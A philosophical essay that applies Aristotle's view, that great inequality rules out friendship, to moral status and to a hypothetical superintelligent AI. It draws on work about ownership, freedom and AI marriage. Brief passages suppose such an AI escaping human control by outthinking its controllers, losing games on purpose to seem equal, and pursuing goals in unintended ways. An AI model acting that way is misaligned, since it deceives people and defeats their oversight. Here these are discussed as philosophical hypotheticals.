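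Confucius and Aristotle knew nothing of each other, so their agreement is some evidence that the demand for equality is not peculiar to the Greeks. The evidence is limited because both lived in societies that ranked people carefully, where friendship may have stood out as the one relationship free of rank. They also disagree about relationships based on use or pleasure, which Aristotle counts as friendships. *Aristotle and Confucians on Friendship* (2021) argues that Confucians would not, and that the Confucian stress on family and Aristotle's stress on equality could supplement each other. The comparison therefore supports Aristotle best on close, chosen friends. For the wider range of ties he calls *philia*, it suggests that people can love each other very well without being equals, as Aristotle himself says of fathers and sons.

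### Merit and moral status

Modern ethics holds that all people have equal moral worth. If that is what "worth" means in Aristotle's formula, then for any two people

worth of A : worth of B = 1 : 1

If worth is the only measure that counts and all people have equal worth, friends should love each other equally, and proportional and numerical equality always coincide. No great disparity could then exist between any two people, even a king and a labourer or a sage and a fool.

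This argument uses one word for both moral status and merit. Moral status concerns whether a being counts morally at all. As Ryland explains it, we have moral reasons not to lie to or exploit a being that has it. Merit is what someone earns or shows by being honest, brave, skilled or useful. A surgeon and a thief have the same status, so it is equally wrong to torture either, and each deserves a fair trial, but it does not follow that they are equally trustworthy. Aristotle's *axia* is merit. Lockwood remarks that it is hard to find any notion of rights or moral personhood in Aristotle, and that his defence of natural slavery seems to deny that we owe anything to human beings as such. Aristotle had therefore not considered and rejected equal status when he compared people's *axia*.

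Friendship depends on merit, unlike basic moral treatment. Everybody has the same moral status, so that status gives nobody a reason to prefer one companion to another. People become friends because they find each other kind, funny, interesting or helpful, and they differ greatly in these qualities. So people can be equal in moral status and still have large gaps between them of the kind Aristotle describes.

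Believing that people have equal status changes which gaps should matter for friendship. Aristotle counts position as a source of worth, and he ranks husbands above wives. Someone who believes in equal status can accept that a king has more power than a labourer but will deny that he therefore deserves more love. The same goes for inherited wealth. These differences may still keep two people from becoming friends, because they live in different places and one is afraid of the other, but that obstacle is social and people could remove it.

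The belief also limits the rule that the better friend should receive more love. Love includes admiration and concern. A man with one wise friend and one foolish friend can reasonably admire the wise one more, but he should not think the foolish one's toothache matters less. Proportion to merit is a sensible standard for admiration but a poor one for concern, and Aristotle's rule does not distinguish between them.

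Requiring equal status makes friendship more demanding in one respect. Ryland imagines that Catherine lacks rights that Ann has, perhaps because Catherine belongs to an outcast group or has dementia. Ryland says they are unequal in a way that friends with different talents are not. If Ann also accepts that Catherine's interests count for less, it is difficult to see how Ann could wish her well as a friend does. Friends may not have to be equal in merit, but each probably has to regard the other as counting equally. Aristotle comes nearest to this idea when he allows that a master can be friends with his slave insofar as the slave is a human being.

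Among human beings, then, Aristotle's claim still holds for close friendships, but only when a great difference in character, rank or anything else keeps two people from sharing a life.

Equal status does even less to bring human beings closer to gods. If status depends on meeting a threshold, such as being able to reason or to suffer, everyone above the threshold may have the same status, however far above it they are. A god who could reason would then be our equal in status and still far surpass us in goodness and wisdom. He would owe us fair treatment, as a sage owes it to a fool, but neither the god nor the sage would owe anyone friendship.

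## Whether a superintelligent AI would be too far above us

A superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Today's systems do not fit that description, but if someone builds one that does, it may be as far above human beings as Aristotle's gods are. His claim in VIII.7 would then seem to rule out friendship with it:

1. Two parties are not friends if a great interval separates them.
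2. A great interval would separate human beings from a superintelligence.
3. Love in proportion to worth could not make up for so great an interval.
4. So no human being could be friends with a superintelligence.

Most philosophers who deny that an AI can be a friend worry instead that it lacks something a friend needs. Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can neither care about a person for that person's own sake nor receive such care. Islam (2026), in *The Illusion of Friendship*, argues that they are not true friends, however supportive they sound, because they have no consciousness, intention or accountability. On this view an AI is like the wine in VIII.2, which cannot love the drinker back. A later system with the right kind of mind might escape this objection, but Aristotle's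 argument would apply to it more strongly the better it became. To consider his argument separately, suppose that the superintelligence can wish people well for their own sake and has a good of its own that they can wish for it.

### Intellect, power, virtue and moral status

A superintelligence is by definition far ahead of us in intellect, but Aristotle's gods surpass us in every good. A gap in one good often does a friendship no harm, so whether a superintelligence would be too far above us to be a friend depends partly on what else it would surpass us in.

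Even in intellect, AI's lead today is uneven. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found serious security flaws in all major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, almost always without human guidance beyond an initial request to look for a flaw. Yet systems built on language models still struggle with some tasks that most people do without effort. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) reports that they have trouble keeping track of the order of events and of how things change over time.

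A system with such weaknesses is not yet a superintelligence, so this is not evidence against the second premise. But it suggests that people may live for some time with AI that is far above them in some respects and below them in others. The learned man and the ignorant man of VIII.8, who can have a friendship of utility because each has what the other lacks, are a better model for that period than Aristotle's gods.

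Intelligence alone does not bring power. A brilliant system has little power if its owners can switch it off. Many researchers expect that a superintelligence would escape such control because it could outthink the people controlling it. It might then be further above us than any king is above a labourer. Whether it escaped would depend partly on what people had connected it to and which decisions they had handed over to it.

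Intellect also does not guarantee virtue, which for Aristotle requires acting well from a settled character. In VI.12 he describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. He calls it praiseworthy if the goal is noble and mere villainy if it is bad. The skill Mythos Preview showed is of this kind, because someone who knows about a security flaw can either repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic cited the risks to cybersecurity when it declined to release the model to the general public.

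A superintelligence could therefore be worse than a decent human being. VIII.6 would then be a more direct obstacle than VIII.7, because Aristotle says there that a good man does not befriend someone more powerful unless that person is also better than he is. If a superintelligence were better than us, it is hard to say by how much. Aristotle mentions in VII.1 a heroic and divine virtue "above us", and reports a saying that an excess of virtue turns men into gods. But in an everyday virtue such as honesty, it seems that a superintelligence could be only slightly better than a person who already tells the truth whenever he should. An honest superintelligence would foresee more of the consequences of what it said, but that is again an advantage in intellect rather than virtue.

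Moral status is separate from merit, and a great difference in it might trouble a friendship differently. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, asks whether anything could have a higher status than a person. He imagines one AI that can feel a trillion times more pleasure than any human, and another capable of achievements and relationships as far beyond our understanding as cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle's. In a house fire, we would save a baby before a dog. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether we should likewise let rescuers save such an AI before us, or whether personhood is the final threshold, beyond which everyone is a peer.

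Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer a reason to favour the threshold. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted as a person anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Rawls compared having these capacities to lying inside a circle, where all points are equally inside, however close they are to the centre. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that letting status rise with the degree of sentience would create a caste system. They add that human beings would lose their place at the top of it if someone built an AI more sentient than we are.

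The threshold view helps the case for friendship, because friends probably have to regard each other as counting equally. If a superintelligence counted for more than a person, it would be wrong to treat the person as an equal. But if both have crossed the final threshold, they do count equally, even if the superintelligence has vastly more merit. The second premise is therefore secure only for intellect. A superintelligence might also surpass us in power and virtue, but that would depend on how people built and controlled it.

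### Whether AI will be our equal, or seem to be

Some defenders of friendship with AI think it can meet the condition of equality. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher lists equality among the conditions people often set for Aristotle's highest kind of friendship. He takes it to mean that the friends see themselves as equals. He considers the objection that a robot is too alien for this, since it is better than us at some things, such as computation, and worse at others.

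Danaher first replies that robots may improve enough to meet the conditions for friendship. He suggests that they may become conscious, present themselves honestly and interact with us in more varied ways. His examples don't include equality, and improvement is an unreliable way to reach it, because a robot that kept improving would soon surpass us.

His second reply is that seeming equal is enough. He argues that we know our human friends only through what they say and do, so we should not demand more of a robot. A superintelligence could seem to be our equal by losing at chess on purpose and asking for advice it did not need. But it would then fail Danaher's condition of honesty, and a person who discovered the pretence might reasonably feel humoured. Parents do let small children win at games without harming their friendship, but they do not expect the children to still believe in those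 victories as adults.

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), Danaher makes a fuller case that robots can plausibly be friends of the highest kind. According to Ryland, Danaher points out there that human friends are never perfectly equal either. Aristotle could agree, since he lets fathers be friends with their sons. This shows that friendship tolerates some inequality, but not whether it tolerates as much as would separate us from a superintelligence.

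Besides arguing from friendships with people who have severe intellectual disabilities, Munn and Weijers expect AI in the near future to know much more than it does now, learn faster and understand emotions, so that it will plausibly be "at least our equals" in these respects. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI is beneath us, but it does not help with an AI that surpasses us, which would be our equal only for a time.

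How long a person and an AI could be friends would depend on how quickly the AI improved. Suppose, for illustration, that friendship is possible as long as neither party has more than twenty times the worth of the other. An AI that started with a twentieth of a person's worth would have to improve by a factor of 20 × 20 = 400 to reach the upper limit. That would take log₂ 400, or about 8.6 years, if its worth doubled every year, and log₁₀ 400, or about 2.6 years, if its worth grew tenfold every year. Someone who made friends with such an AI would soon be in the position of the man in IX.3 whose childhood friend outgrows him. By Aristotle's advice, the AI should still favour its old friend over a stranger.

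The comparison assumes that the same individual keeps improving. Companies often replace an old model with a new one, so a person's AI friend might stay near the human level while its successors went far beyond it. The great disparity would then be between the person and the successors, and the person could keep the friend for as long as the company kept it running.

### What the distance would prevent

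If a superintelligence far surpassed us, whether it could still be our friend would depend on why such a great disparity ends friendship. Aristotle's text suggests four explanations, all of which imply that we can't be friends with gods, but they have different implications for AI.

The explanation least favorable to friendship with a superintelligent AI is that the inferior cannot love enough in return. If a human being can give at most twenty times the least love that makes someone a friend, he can never love an AI in proportion to its worth once that is a thousand times his own. Making the AI more affectionate would not help, because he would then owe it even more love. The AI might forgive the shortfall, as gods and parents do, but if it did not, a large enough lead in any good would rule out friendship, however well the two got on.

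Aristotle's claim counts much less against friendship with a superintelligent AI if the obstacle is that the superior finds nothing to love in the inferior. A god who lacks nothing may have no reason to love people, but the designers of an AI have some influence over what it values. Munn and Weijers say that giving an AI its users' wellbeing as a goal is a matter of programming. That may be too optimistic, because an AI might pursue such a goal in ways its designers did not intend. Even if the designers succeeded, one could object that the love was more theirs than the AI's. But parents do not choose to love a newborn either, and Aristotle counts their love as *philia*. He also says that the mutual love of friends involves choice, so an AI that reflected on its concern for people and kept it would come closer to being a friend than one that could not reflect on it.

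A superintelligence might also need things from us, such as electricity and repairs, at least at first. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers an AI that reasons far better than we do but does not know what it is like to be human. He compares it to an expert on colour who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and does not know what it is like to see red. People might be able to tell such an AI something it could not work out for itself, which would give it a reason to seek their company.

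If friendship fails only where two parties have nothing in common, a superintelligence could be our friend however far above us it was. Aristotle finds it ridiculous to imagine gods making contracts, but an AI could make agreements with people and keep them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could have both of Rawls's capacities even if it felt nothing. They do not think today's systems have these capacities, and they expect that someone would have to design them in deliberately. An AI with both capacities would meet the condition in VIII.11, being able to share in law or be party to an agreement, although Aristotle applies it there only to human beings.

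The remaining explanation, that the two cannot share a life of conversation and thought, is the hardest to apply to AI. Conitzer's comparison with ants suggests how little of such a life might be possible. He is writing about how to control a superintelligence, not whether to befriend it, and he asks how ants could have made human beings serve them on the ants' own terms. In one of his imaginary memoirs by people who serve ants, the people learn to tell the ants where to find food and where predators are. When a fungus destroys the colonies, the people know what is wrong but cannot explain it, because the ants have no concept of infectious disease. People who can talk to ants only about food and predators are not sharing thought with them in Aristotle's sense.

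In another memoir, the people have given up asking the ants what they want. A "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" debates what the ants would choose if they understood modern physics, and engineers send some ants off in spaceships at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand these options would have to be different from actual ants. For a similar reason, Aristotle says that we should wish a friend the greatest human goods, but not that he become a god. A superintelligence that followed this rule would know which options to leave aside when it tried to help us. But it would decide without consulting us, as the council does with the ants, and friends usually discuss such things with each other.

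The gap may be smaller than the one between people and ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that an AI will understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, in which case people could follow it with a lot of effort and help. He finds it implausible that human beings are already close to the limit of intelligence, since they appeared so recently. He finds it more plausible that language and culture will let us keep learning, although he notes that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after its discovery. If we could follow the AI, it would resemble the philosophy teacher in IX.1, whose pupil shares the activity but is not as good at it.

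Even a very superior mind need not spend all its time on activities at its own level. A mathematician can enjoy playing cards with her grandfather, and their friendship does not depend on whether he can follow her proofs. For Aristotle, the important thing is that she enjoys the game. The definition of a superintelligence does not settle whether it would enjoy gossip or gardening.

Differences in speed could be as awkward as differences in understanding. Schwitzgebel mentions an AI that might experience a thousand years in a day. If a person paused for ten seconds to think of a word, such an AI would experience a wait of about six weeks. It could slow itself down. It could also give the conversation only a tiny part of its attention, but then it would hardly be spending its days with us as a friend would.

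On the other hand, an AI would escape one of the limits on human friendship. In IX.10 Aristotle says that a person cannot have many close friends because he cannot live with many people and divide himself up among them. Schwitzgebel describes an AI that splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday and merges on Wednesday into one individual who remembers what each copy did. It could spend all of Tuesday with each of a thousand people. Aristotle also warns that someone with many friends will have to rejoice with one while grieving with another, which separate copies could do. It is less clear whom each person would have as a friend on Wednesday. If the merged AI took its character from all thousand copies, each person's friend from Tuesday might have changed a great deal overnight.

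### A superior that we made

A superintelligence would also differ from Aristotle's gods in having human makers. When Aristotle compares benefactors with artists in IX.7, he says that every craftsman loves his own work more than it would love him if it came to life, a case that was only hypothetical until recently. His reason is that everyone loves existing, that we exist by being active, and that the work is in a way its maker in action, so a potter who loves existing also loves his pot.

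If Aristotle is right, the makers of a superintelligence would tend to love it more than it loved them, because they made it. Under his rule of proportion, they also should love it more, because they would be the inferiors. Fathers and benefactors go against this rule when they love more, since they are the superiors. The makers' tendency to love more would not close a very large gap, though, because human love has an upper limit.

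Aristotle says that children can never fully repay their parents, and a superintelligence might owe its makers a similar debt for its existence. Each could then claim to be the other's superior, the makers because they caused it to exist and the AI because of its intellect. Schwitzgebel thinks the makers would owe the greater debt. He argues that if we created an AI that was psychologically like us, we would owe it more than we owe human strangers, because we would be responsible for its existence and largely for whether it was happy. This seems right where the makers could have foreseen that it would be miserable. It also suggests that they should not appeal to its gratitude to win its love.

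Few people would be makers of a superintelligence. A company's engineers might love it as poets love their poems, but a farmer who talked to it in the evenings would not have that reason to love it. He might have written a few sentences of the text it was trained on, but that is a weak basis for parental feeling. The argument from IX.7 therefore applies to the engineers but not to most people, who would remain as far below the AI as before.

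### A superior that someone owns

Unlike a god, a superintelligence may have an owner. Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, argues that ownership would spoil any friendship with it. An AI that could be a friend would be capable of genuine care and of forming its own intentions, which would make it a person or very like one. But companies will make and sell such systems for the foreseeable future, and a person who is sold and used is a slave. Klingsheim concludes that humans could have at best a compromised friendship with an AI, and perhaps none.

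In Klingsheim's example, a woman called Anya buys an AI called Em for company. Em is kind to Anya and comes to care for her. Anya likes Em too, but she wants a new car, so she decides to sell Em. Klingsheim points out that the same abilities that make Em capable of friendship make the sale seem sinister.

Aristotle would recognise the difficulty, since he says that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave. But his defence of slavery in the *Politics* would, oddly, make the superintelligence the natural master of its owner, because he says that whoever can foresee things by thinking is by nature the ruler. He also says there that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, but he did not consider that a tool clever enough to replace slaves might be in their position.

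Klingsheim's argument depends on the law, not on a difference in worth. If the law stopped treating such an AI as property, Anya could no longer sell Em, and that obstacle to friendship would be gone. But an AI without an owner might also be impossible to control.

### Whether a kind superior could still be a friend

Suppose that a superintelligence has no owner and uses its great power over us kindly. Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if no one ever does. On this view, a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, and so are people who can neither resist nor overrule a superintelligence, however well it treats them. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. A republican would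 answer that even a lucky pet has only the freedom its owner allows.

This objection about freedom also affects friendship. Pettit suggests that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Similarly, Aristotle says in IX.2 that comrades should speak frankly to each other. Someone who lived at the mercy of a superintelligence would have a reason to please it, and might come to agree with everything it said, as a courtier does with a king. The AI could ask him to be frank, but he would know that it could change its mind.

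Parents have great power over small children and are still their friends, but they answer to courts, neighbours and grandparents, and their power shrinks as the children grow up. Neither need be true of a superintelligence, so the example of parents doesn't answer the republican objection. If its designers made it incapable of ever wanting to harm us, most of the danger would be gone, but it would be doubtful how far its kindness was its own choice, and Aristotle expects friends to choose each other. The objection therefore applies to an AI whose power nobody can check, whatever its intelligence, and is no reason to refuse the friendship of a superintelligence that courts or other institutions could restrain.

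Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a similar worry about justice. Rawls thought people have reason to cooperate on fair terms because their physical and mental powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, and because they all depend on the same limited resources. Even an AI with roughly human abilities could upset these conditions, since it might copy itself easily, live indefinitely and need electricity instead of food. It might be able to cooperate with us but not need to. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's observation that gods do not need to live in a city, and ask whether the same could be true of artificial persons.

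If friendship and justice extend equally far, as Aristotle says in VIII.9, losing one would mean losing the other. But someone who does not need to be just to us can still be just. An AI with a sense of justice could keep its agreements because it thought it should, just as Aristotle's supremely happy people want friends without needing their help. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call for a new political philosophy to work out what human and artificial persons owe one another, and do not conclude that justice between us and such an AI is impossible.

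Marriage is a good case for considering these worries together, because Aristotle counts husband and wife among unequal friends in VIII.7. Cheong imagines Brad, a lonely novelist who pays five million dollars for Amer, a superintelligent companion. Amer plans his days, reads his manuscripts and later helps to bring up his orphaned nephew. After nearly thirty years, Brad wants her to have a wife's authority to make decisions for him and the boy. Cheong assumes that Amer is as reliable as anyone could wish, but still argues that the law should not let people marry such companions.

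None of Cheong's main reasons is that Amer is too far above Brad. A marriage joins two families, and Amer has no relatives to bring. A wife's staying means something because she could leave, but Amer stays as long as Brad keeps paying. The company that made her can also change her personality or switch her off, so a third party is always present in the relationship. Cheong adds that Amer is hardly a separate person, because the company fitted her to Brad's preferences and she reflects him. When Aristotle calls a friend "another self", he means someone who is good in his own right and acts well of his own accord. Amer would not qualify if her whole character came from Brad's profile.

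Amer's abilities matter more in Cheong's argument about property. If a thousand companions like her inherited their owners' money, they might buy an island together or sway an election. Cheong would therefore give Amer legal authority for particular tasks, such as making medical decisions under a power of attorney, but would not let her become a spouse or own wealth independently.

These limits would protect people from Amer's power but would not let her leave. Freeing her would answer Cheong's complaint that she cannot choose to stay and Klingsheim's that she is a slave, but it would also remove one of the main checks on what she could do to Brad, who by then depends on her for almost everything. Human couples face a milder form of this problem, and the law lets either partner leave and protects each from the other. It could try to do the same for Brad and Amer, provided that it could still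 restrain someone so much cleverer than the people enforcing it.
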